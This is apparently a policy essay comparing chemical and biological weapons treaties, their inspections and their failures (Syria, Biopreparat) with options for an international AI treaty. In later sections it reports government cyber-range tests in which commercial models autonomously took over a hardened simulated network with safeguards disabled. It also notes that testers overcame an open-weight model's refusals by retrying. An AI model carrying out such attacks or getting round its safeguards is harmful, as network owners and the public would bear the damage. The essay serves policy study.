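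All this is good evidence that states can prove they are disarming when they want to. But inspectors who watch chemical weapons being incinerated can count only the ones the state has declared.

Inspectors do not regularly check some of the chemicals that states have declared. The treaty allows police forces to keep tear gas, for example, but bans it as a method of warfare, and inspectors have no right to make routine checks on tear gas stocks. Laboratories working for the OPCW found one type, CS, in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine had collected along the front line. The OPCW's director-general told members in November 2025 that the organisation could not verify that states used such chemicals only for permitted purposes.

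### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States and to avoid American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Its government therefore had a strong motive to hand over some of its chemical weapons, though perhaps a weaker motive to hand over all of them.

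Syria's declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction abroad. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the 152nd monthly report on the subject.

Inspectors soon noticed inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. From 2014 they recorded 26 outstanding issues, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 concern large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared, or whose fate inspectors could not verify. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, gave Syria 90 days to resolve all the outstanding issues. Syria also had to declare the weapons it still held, and to say where it had made and stored those used in three attacks in March 2017. It did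 none of this, and the suspension of its rights followed nine months later.

After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and taken 19 samples. Rotting barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare agents. In January 2026 the authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages of documents. The OPCW has begun a complete inventory of the programme (OPCW, 2026).

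Inspections in Syria were difficult even with a cooperative government. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. The area was too dangerous for an immediate visit, so the OPCW advised the authorities to leave the cylinders in place and keep them safe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day, they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders. The Syrian authorities opened an investigation.

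The most important discovery came in May 2026, when a team searched several undeclared sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, as well as thousands more pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). France's delegate told the UN Security Council that the find was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme.

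In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Members had originally required Syria to complete the three measures from 2020 first, and it had completed none of them by late May. In November 2025 they had changed the rules to let the Executive Council decide for itself, and the Council was rewarding a cooperative government before disarmament was finished.

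OPCW teams verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). This was the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In late November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). Syria has told other members that it lacks the money and expertise to finish alone, and the OPCW depends on voluntary contributions for most of its own costs there.

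The Assad government never convinced OPCW inspectors that its declaration was complete, but it kept some of its chemical bombs for as long as it stayed in power. The inspectors told members year after year that something was missing and could not say where it was. The OPCW's director-general said in November 2025 that the government had "continuously but unsuccessfully tried to mislead" the inspectors, which gives the inspections too much credit. The inspections fell well short of timely detection, since Syrian forces went on using chemical weapons in the meantime.

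### The inspection nobody has requested

The CWC allows challenge inspections to address suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it.

Inspectors can arrive in the accused state on 12 hours' notice, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). The state can then take up to 108 hours to bargain over the boundary of the site and what it will show before it has to let the team in, for a total of five days. Traces of a nerve agent can survive five days of hurried clean-up, but an AI model's weights could be deleted from a server in minutes.

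No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW still prepares for one. Its recruitment notice *Inspector (P-3)* lists readiness for such inspections among the inspectorate's tasks. Members have probably held back for political reasons. An accuser has to reveal enough intelligence to direct inspectors to a particular building, which may expose the source of that intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. It may also retaliate with a request of its own. The longer members go without using the procedure, the more hostile the first request will look.

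Members can also take the milder step of asking another state for an explanation. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania did this over allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, and the exchange of letters was still going on in March 2026. The OPCW's staff have no authority to open such a case themselves.

The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some governments, but it would deter more if anyone had ever carried one out. After almost thirty years without one, a government with something to hide has good reason to expect that its rivals will hold back again. An AI treaty could avoid part of this problem by letting its inspectorate start short-notice inspections without waiting for an accuser, or by requiring a few every year so that none of them amounts to an accusation.

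### What inspection is worth if cheats hide elsewhere

Undeclared chemical weapons have mostly come to light without routine inspections. Libya joined the CWC in 2004 and declared a stockpile, but the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 revealed mustard gas shells that his government had not declared. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Russia had never declared Novichok agents, which first became known abroad in the early 1990s, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet programme, went public.

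Even if inspectors mostly visit compliant sites, their visits make cheating harder, which is a reason for an AI treaty to pay for inspections too. Without them, a government that wanted chemical weapons could order extra thiodiglycol for an ink factory, divert half of it, and make the weapons in a corner of an existing pesticide plant. The staff, pipework and suppliers would already be in place, and outsiders would see what looked like ordinary business.

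Declarations and inspections make that plan much riskier. The factory's books would have to match both its stocks and the trade figures, because exporting and importing states both report shipments of Schedule 2 chemicals. A careful cheat would do better to build a separate plant, which means buying equipment through front companies and hiring people who can keep quiet. This takes longer and costs more, and each purchase or recruit gives foreign intelligence services another chance to notice.

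The violation also becomes easier to prove. A government that makes 20 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical at an undeclared plant has broken the treaty. Whoever finds the plant does not have to prove intent, which is usually the hardest thing to establish about dual-use technology.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If inspectors regularly checked commercial data centres, a government that wanted to train a banned model could not simply use one of those centres. It would need its own chips, electricity and engineers, separate from the civilian industry. That would give others more to notice, though how easily they would notice it is a separate question.

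It is hard to tell how much hiding the CWC has prevented. No public report describes a routine industry inspection that uncovered a weapons programme, which could mean that inspections deterred cheats from using declared plants or that no cheat ever planned to use one. Trade figures are a weaker check than they seem, because the importing and exporting countries' numbers often disagree for innocent reasons. Syria did keep weapons at sites it never declared, which fits the argument that inspections push cheats away from declared plants, but its chemical industry was small and offered few places to hide a programme. A country with thousands of chemical plants would be a better test, but so far nobody has caught one trying to hide a weapons programme.

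## Biopreparat and the record of a ban without inspections

The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme inside a large civilian industry while bound by the treaty that has no inspectors. From 1974 its scientists developed germ weapons at institutes that officially worked on vaccines and pesticides. American satellites photographed suspicious buildings early on, but Western governments learned how big the programme was only in 1989, when the director of one institute defected.

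### What members have instead of inspectors

A BWC member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations, where the accused state can deny everything, or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia now has it. Members also hold a review conference every five years, but it decides by consensus, so a member suspected of cheating can block any decision. States are supposed to bring a report on their own compliance to the conference. In 2022, only two members in the Middle East did, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit.

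Members did not start exchanging information under the yearly confidence-building measures until 1987, so the measures could not help against Biopreparat for its first 13 years. The Soviet Union took part from the first round but left out its weapons work.

Members did not design these reports to detect cheating. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, reminded them in August 2025 that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2025). By then, 35 members had never submitted one, down from 62 in 2020. *BWC confidence building measures* records that 2021 was the first year in which more than half the members submitted reports. Nobody is formally responsible for summarising them.

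Few officials seem to read the reports regularly either. When the support unit polled about 60 national officials in 2024, 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' reports and 29% said they never did. About 65% of the reports sent in by August 2025 were open only to other members, so outside researchers could not read them.

Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, attribute most of the gaps more to small staffs and frequent turnover than to political resistance. Feakes added that many of the officials who compile the reports have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. These causes are reassuring about the states concerned, but they also make a missing report almost useless as a warning sign.

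### A weapons programme with a civilian address

The fullest history of the Soviet programme is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, two arms control scholars who interviewed former weapons scientists. The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind after decades of political interference, and military money was a way to rebuild it.

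The Soviet government founded Biopreparat in April 1974, two years after it signed the BWC and eleven months before the treaty took effect. Biopreparat officially belonged to the civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defence paid for much of its work, and generals ran it. Its institute at Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked on bacteria, including those that cause plague and anthrax. Its Vector institute, in Siberia, worked on viruses, including smallpox.

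Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992, said that it employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole programme, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000. He had earlier run a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in one wartime production run. Historians doubt some of Alibek's stories, such as his claim that the Red Army used tularaemia, a bacterial disease, at Stalingrad. But the Stepnogorsk plant did exist, and American officials walked through it in 1995.

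Biopreparat also made real vaccines and medicines, which gave it a legitimate reason to own fermenters and high-security laboratories. Managers prepared cover stories, which they called legends, that described the work to outsiders as public health and farming projects and to staff with a low clearance as defence against biological weapons. Only a small group knew the full purpose. KGB officers watched the institutes and controlled contact with foreigners.

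Staff who learned the truth also needed a reason to carry on. Alibek recalled that when he joined, an officer told him about the treaty and said that the Americans had signed it too and were lying. Alibek believed him. The United States had in fact closed its offensive programme after Nixon's announcement in 1969, but it had no agreed way to prove this to Moscow. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had made matters worse by using a double agent to feed the Soviet Union false reports of a continuing secret programme. It is unclear how far Soviet leaders relied on those reports.

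In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites and found rusting or converted buildings. He concluded that the American programme was over, though his superiors wanted him to report the opposite. A few days of access had changed the mind of one of the Soviet programme's most senior scientists, 17 years after Biopreparat began. In the compliance condition, the belief that the Americans were cheating had lowered N, the shame attached to breaking the ban. A norm-only ban is vulnerable to this because each side can tell its own scientists that the other has already broken the promise.

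### What outsiders knew, and when

Foreign governments had quite a few warnings.

| When | What outsiders had | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Satellite photographs of suspected germ weapons plants, soon reported in the American press | A vaccine or pesticide factory can look much the same from above |
| 1979–80 | Reports of many anthrax deaths in the city of Sverdlovsk | The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and nobody could go and check |
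| 1984 | Émigrés' accounts of genetic engineering for weapons | Much of it was second-hand, and scientists were already disputing American claims of toxin warfare in South-East Asia |
| From 1987 | Soviet confidence-building reports | Other members had no right to check them |
| October 1989 | Testimony of Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director | He was one witness, the Soviet government denied it, and London and Washington kept it secret |
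| January 1991 | American and British visits to four institutes | The hosts had time to prepare and closed off important rooms |
| 1992 | Admissions by President Boris Yeltsin, and Alibek's testimony | They established that the programme had existed, but could not show that all of it had stopped |

The best early clue to the Soviet weapons programme came from Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, an army laboratory there, and at least 66 people died. The KGB took away hospital records. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. Soviet doctors were still presenting this account to American scientists in 1988.

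The Soviet account was a believable lie, because anthrax did kill livestock in the region and people can catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government against germ weapons in the 1960s, found the account plausible in the 1980s.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. In 1993 they and American colleagues showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson had by then taken a team to the city to trace the source of the spores. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) describes how the team interviewed relatives and survivors and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same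 line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay along the wind's path.

The team relied on little more than interviews, a map and weather data, all of which a visiting doctor could have gathered in 1979. It reached its answer fifteen years late because nobody outside the Soviet Union had a right to investigate there. The team also estimated that the escaped spores might have weighed less than a gram, so counting materials would not have revealed the accident.

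Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a business trip to Paris. He described the network of institutes and its work on plague that antibiotics could not cure. If Biopreparat had employed an average of 15,000 people since 1974, half of Alibek's figure of 30,000, its staff had done more than 200,000 person-years of work before a senior insider told the West about it.

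The British and American governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, in private. They were negotiating with him over German reunification and nuclear weapons, and did not want to weaken him against his hardliners. In January 1991 he let their experts visit four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British member of the team, later wrote that officials at Obolensk claimed a quarantine to keep the team out of some laboratories, and argued over access to a chamber for testing explosive devices. At Vector, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but their superiors contradicted them. The visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, although their hosts did not admit to one.

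Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said publicly in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. In its confidence-building report that year, Russia conceded that it had run an offensive programme until March 1992, but denied building up stocks. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed on mutual visits in September 1992. Teams visited several civilian sites before the arrangement broke down over access to military ones. No foreign inspector has been inside the Russian army's main germ laboratories. The United States has said in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

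### The protocol that failed in 2001

These revelations, and the discovery of an Iraqi germ weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, persuaded BWC members to try adding verification. A group of experts studied 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and judged that combining some of them could be useful. Formal negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995.

The negotiations went slowly. When the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) circulated a text two years later, negotiators had not agreed how soon states should make their first declaration or whether to send it to a new organisation. Even the word "verification" before "protocol" was still in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording.

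By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Members would have had to declare biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new organisation would have made up to 120 visits a year, many of them to randomly chosen declared sites, with two weeks' notice and two days on site. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspect facility, but the organisation's council would have had to vote for it. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it.

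The United States rejected the protocol text in July 2001, and the negotiations stopped. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect, because a state could hide a small weapons programme among many legitimate laboratories or simply not declare it. He also said that visits would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk, and worried about pressure to loosen export controls.

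The United States could consistently call the same inspections too weak and too intrusive, though critics found this odd. Inspectors can learn a company's recipe without learning whether a laboratory across town is making weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States was claiming that any inspections thorough enough to work would be more intrusive than it could accept. It was partly responsible for the weakness it complained about, since its negotiators, under pressure from the drug industry, had spent years trying to narrow the visits.

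The US government also had secret biodefence projects to protect, several of which *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. The United States described the projects as defensive but had left them out of its confidence-building reports. A rival that discovered the bomblet would have found that explanation hard to believe, much as Western visitors disbelieved what they heard at Obolensk. The Nevada factory supported Mahley's point about detection, because it was small and its parts were openly sold.

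### Would the protocol have caught Biopreparat?

The protocol would probably have exposed part of the program. Biopreparat depended on large civilian institutes with high-security laboratories, and Obolensk and Vector would have been hard to leave off a declaration. In 1991, visitors saw test chambers that made little sense for vaccine research, even though their access was limited and their hosts had prepared for them. Regular visits from the mid-1970s would at least have forced managers to keep such equipment elsewhere.

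Soviet officials thought so too. They planned how to prepare the institutes for foreign visitors as Gorbachev's government moved towards accepting inspections in the late 1980s. In 1988, according to Alibek and later American investigators, the army took a large stock of anthrax from storage, mixed it with bleach and buried it on an island in the Aral Sea. American contractors who cleaned up the burial pits in 2002 estimated that the pits had held 100 to 200 tonnes. The prospect of inspection led the army to get rid of this evidence, which was also its supply of ready-made anthrax.

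Inspections would probably have worked less well at the army's own laboratories. Moscow kept foreigners out of them even after admitting to the programme, so it would probably not have opened them in 1980. Or it could have declared them as biodefence sites, which the BWC permits, and shown visitors the vaccine research. An investigation of Compound 19 would have needed a vote, and the Soviet Union had many friendly states that might have opposed it.

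Inspectors in Iraq had much broader powers after 1991, backed by the Security Council, but still needed four years to get an admission. They made progress by tracing the nutrient broth in which bacteria grow. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for roughly 17. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. Material accounting can therefore work for biological weapons when a country has to import its supplies, but the Soviet Union made its own.

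The Soviet Union also probably would not have joined such a protocol in the 1970s, when it opposed on-site inspection in general. But a refusal would at least have been informative, whereas under the BWC as written it could remain a member in good standing while running a germ weapons programme.

### The working group in late 2026

After 2001, the members avoided formal talks on verification for two decades. The United States had ended the earlier talks, but in 2021 it proposed a new working group, according to CBW Events, a website that follows the treaty's meetings. The 2022 review conference set up a group that covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and makes decisions by consensus.

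The group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. In August 2026 it held its ninth session, which Richard Guthrie covered daily in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Most delegations supported the draft's general direction, but Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the part on verification. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, a Dutch diplomat won agreement on the scope of future verification talks by borrowing the structure of the treaty's first article. The talks could cover prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

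By the end of the session, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. The figure is a poor measure of how close they are to a deal, because no part is final until they accept the whole, and the remaining text includes old disputes over export controls. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records a warning from Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

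Even if the BWC Working Group's talks fully succeeded, they would not bring inspectors. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which delegates have revised many times since, would create another working group to develop verification measures. That group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site checks, investigations and possibly a permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, 57 years after the treaty took effect. The draft would also raise the support unit's staff from four to seven and set up a mechanism to review new science.

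The working group's last scheduled session before the 2027 review conference opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump suggested a way round the deadlock, promising that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Software could compare members' reports with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, and flag oddities for human analysts. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* favours a voluntary trial but expects such a system to flag open countries too often and secretive ones too rarely, because it relies on available data. Smith and colleagues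 add that the BWC has no body to judge or act on the results. The Soviet record supports their caution, because governments had leads from 1975 onwards but no right to follow them up.

### Did the norm fail, or hold everywhere else?

This history can be read as a failure of the norm. The Soviet Union, a founding member and depositary of the treaty, ran the largest germ weapons programme in history for the treaty's first 17 years, and expanded it after promising not to have one. The violation came to light through defectors and the Soviet collapse, and nobody was punished for it. South Africa, also a member, ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

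Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, is more hopeful, arguing that biological weapons did not spread as many commentators feared and that the BWC played a major part in this. No government today openly claims to have them. The norm also had some influence inside the Soviet programme, since Pasechnik and Alibek both described moral unease as one reason for leaving. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful militarily, because a government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having and can hardly train ordinary troops to use it.

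The hopeful reading is right about most states, but it probably overstates the treaty's effect. Most members never had a programme or much reason to want one, so their compliance is weak evidence that the norm restrained them. The need for secrecy also didn't keep the Soviet programme small. Hiding mainly made the programme more expensive and less convenient, which a superpower could tolerate, and treaty membership made the civilian cover more believable.

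A norm that holds among everyone else can even make cheating more attractive. Once the United States had given up its germ weapons, a secret Soviet arsenal offered an advantage it would have lacked in an open arms race. In the compliance condition, other states' honesty raises G for a state that cheats. The damage stayed limited because both superpowers had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union never found a good occasion to use its anthrax. A norm with one large violator may still be well worth having if a weapon's harm grows only in proportion to the number of countries that own it, but it is worth far less if a single secret owner could gain a decisive advantage.

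## How general-purpose AI differs from a chemical or biological agent

A treaty can ban sarin without banning the rest of chemistry. Banning an AI model that can break into well-defended computer networks would be harder, because the same model also writes ordinary software for paying customers.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, low distinguishability raises the minimum inspection a ban needs, and high integration lowers the maximum that states will accept, because inspectors would see more secrets unrelated to the ban.

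General-purpose AI does badly on both scales, and so does biology. An essay in War on the Rocks notes that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the building around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The essay adds that ordinary politics also helped defeat the BWC's verification protocol, so the technology only partly explains the protocol's failure.

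| Property | Chemical agents | Biological agents | General-purpose AI | Model it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable from civilian work | Mostly | Partly | Hardly | Neither |
| Easy to copy | No | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes, anywhere | CWC before release, neither afterwards |
| Visible inputs | Ingredients and reactors | Common laboratory equipment | Many chips and much power to train, far less to run | CWC, for training |
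| Suppliers | Thousands | Thousands | A few, for advanced chips | CWC |
| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Very fast | BWC, because it is quicker to agree |
| Economic and military value | Low to moderate | Low for most states | High | CWC, if states will accept it |
| What defenders need | Small samples | Small samples | The full capability | Neither |
| Danger to the builder | Local accidents | Outbreaks at home | Possibly catastrophic | BWC, if governments believe it |

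### A hardened network and a product on sale

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company with good security. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but nobody deliberately put one in Zero Energy.

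On 1 December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two commercial OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of 168 dollars (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost 429 dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed in every run.

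AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the test is strong evidence that the capability exists.

OpenAI agrees that it does, and rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with safeguards it considered sufficient.

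### A skill that comes with general ability

AISI increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The models' behaviour in Zero Energy fits this view. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. A software company would want the same abilities in a model that fixes its programs. A chemist who gives up making sarin can still make plastics, but a developer who tried to train a model without these abilities would probably get one that is worse at programming.

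The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) deals with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, such as thiodiglycol, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the convention as a model for AI for that reason. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with older weapons technologies, therefore exaggerates the contrast with chemistry when it calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable".

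Companies can also separate the uses of AI to some extent by controlling access. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). But these arrangements depend on OpenAI's servers and staff. A chemist can identify sarin from a sample, whoever owns it, whereas the same Astra weights can serve as a programming assistant or a hacking tool, depending on which requests the surrounding software allows.

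### Copies that nobody can recall

OPCW inspectors could confirm that a tonne of nerve agent was gone by watching it burn, but watching someone delete an AI model would not rule out other copies. Any copy works as well as the original, and a model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive.

A state could destroy its stocks of germs in front of inspectors, keep one vial and grow more, just as it could delete an AI model and keep a hidden copy. But to rebuild a biological weapon, it would still need a laboratory, a production plant and people who knew how to turn a culture into a weapon, whereas anyone with the right file and suitable computers can run an AI model.

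A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor users, improve the safeguards, ban customers or withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, these options are "lost permanently", according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can run the model on private machines and can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models in 2026, their safeguards barely hindered the tests. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by retrying a few times.

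AISI also measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on cyber ranges it matched those released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If an open-weight model trailed GPT-6 Astra by four to seven months, anyone could download a model with similar skills between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

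Inspections would therefore have to take place before release, when inspectors could concentrate on a small number of developers. After release, they would have to deal with everyone who had downloaded the file, and neither treaty offers a way to do that. States could still forbid harmful uses and prosecute offenders, but they could no longer enforce a ban on possession.

There are also reasons to allow a release. AISI notes that open-weight models let people keep their data private and adapt the models to their own work, and allow some safety research that closed models rule out. It is also too late to stop the release of some biological tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most AI tools built for biology are already open-weight, and some of the abilities that could help a weapons maker are useful in medicine.

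### Easier to see than a germ factory, at first

Outsiders have much more to look for when a frontier AI model is being trained than when a biological weapon is being made. Training takes a very large number of specialised chips and enough electricity to run them for weeks or months. Biological weapons need much less conspicuous equipment. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that early efforts to control these weapons even considered restrictions on breweries.

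The chip industry is also far more concentrated than the chemical industry. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the production of the most advanced ones. TSMC in turn relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Treaty inspectors could use these companies' sales records to find out who has enough chips for a large training run. The OPCW can't rely on the records of a few companies, and has to choose which of about 5,000 industrial sites to inspect.

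AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this advantage probably won't last, because AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers could withhold. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have strong incentives to replace foreign suppliers, and better algorithms can get more out of each chip.

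These are good reasons not to build a permanent treaty on today's supply chain. But a bottleneck can be useful even if it lasts only a few years, and the CWC has operated without one. The more serious weakness is that chips limit training much more than use. At the prices AISI reported, an attack on a network like Zero Energy would cost a few hundred dollars in model usage, and satellites would not detect it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rates AI as "unobservable" and cheap to enter, which is fair for copying a model but not for training a frontier model from scratch. A verified ban would have to concentrate on training, where engineers have proposed several ways to monitor the chips.

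### Fast progress and a valuable product

Sarin is essentially the same substance today as when German chemists discovered it in 1938, but AI models became much better at hacking in seven months of 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, a weakly defended company network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was taking over the hardened network every time.

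AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long human experts would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In a year, the length would almost triple at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second.

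Rapid progress in AI is one reason to prefer the BWC model, because a treaty without inspections is quicker to negotiate. Britain proposed a biological weapons ban in 1968, and states signed one in 1972. The CWC's drafters began detailed work in 1980 and finished in 1992. An AI treaty that took twelve years would probably arrive too late to prevent the systems it targeted, and even a treaty negotiated quickly would need its definitions updated regularly.

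AI's value is an argument for a verified ban, like the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), rather than a norm-only ban. Lewis describes biological weapons as easy to make but hard to use. Advanced AI, by contrast, earns money for companies and helps armed forces with intelligence, logistics and planning. This increases the gain from cheating, so a ban needs a higher probability of detection to deter it. It also makes governments and companies less willing to accept a ban.

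AI Frontiers adds that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. A state that slightly exceeded an agreed limit on AI would gain only a little, so small violations would matter less than a hidden nuclear weapon. However, states would always be tempted to cheat, because every step beyond the limit would bring some benefit. The article accepts that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its builder a lasting lead. A treaty banning superintelligence could not then rely on small violations bringing only small gains.

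### Defenders need the same model

The CWC allows a member to keep up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection. Small amounts are enough to test gas masks and antidotes, and a soldier wearing the mask does not need nerve agent. Cyber defenders, by contrast, need a model that can find flaws at least as well as the attackers' model, and they have to run it on a huge amount of software.

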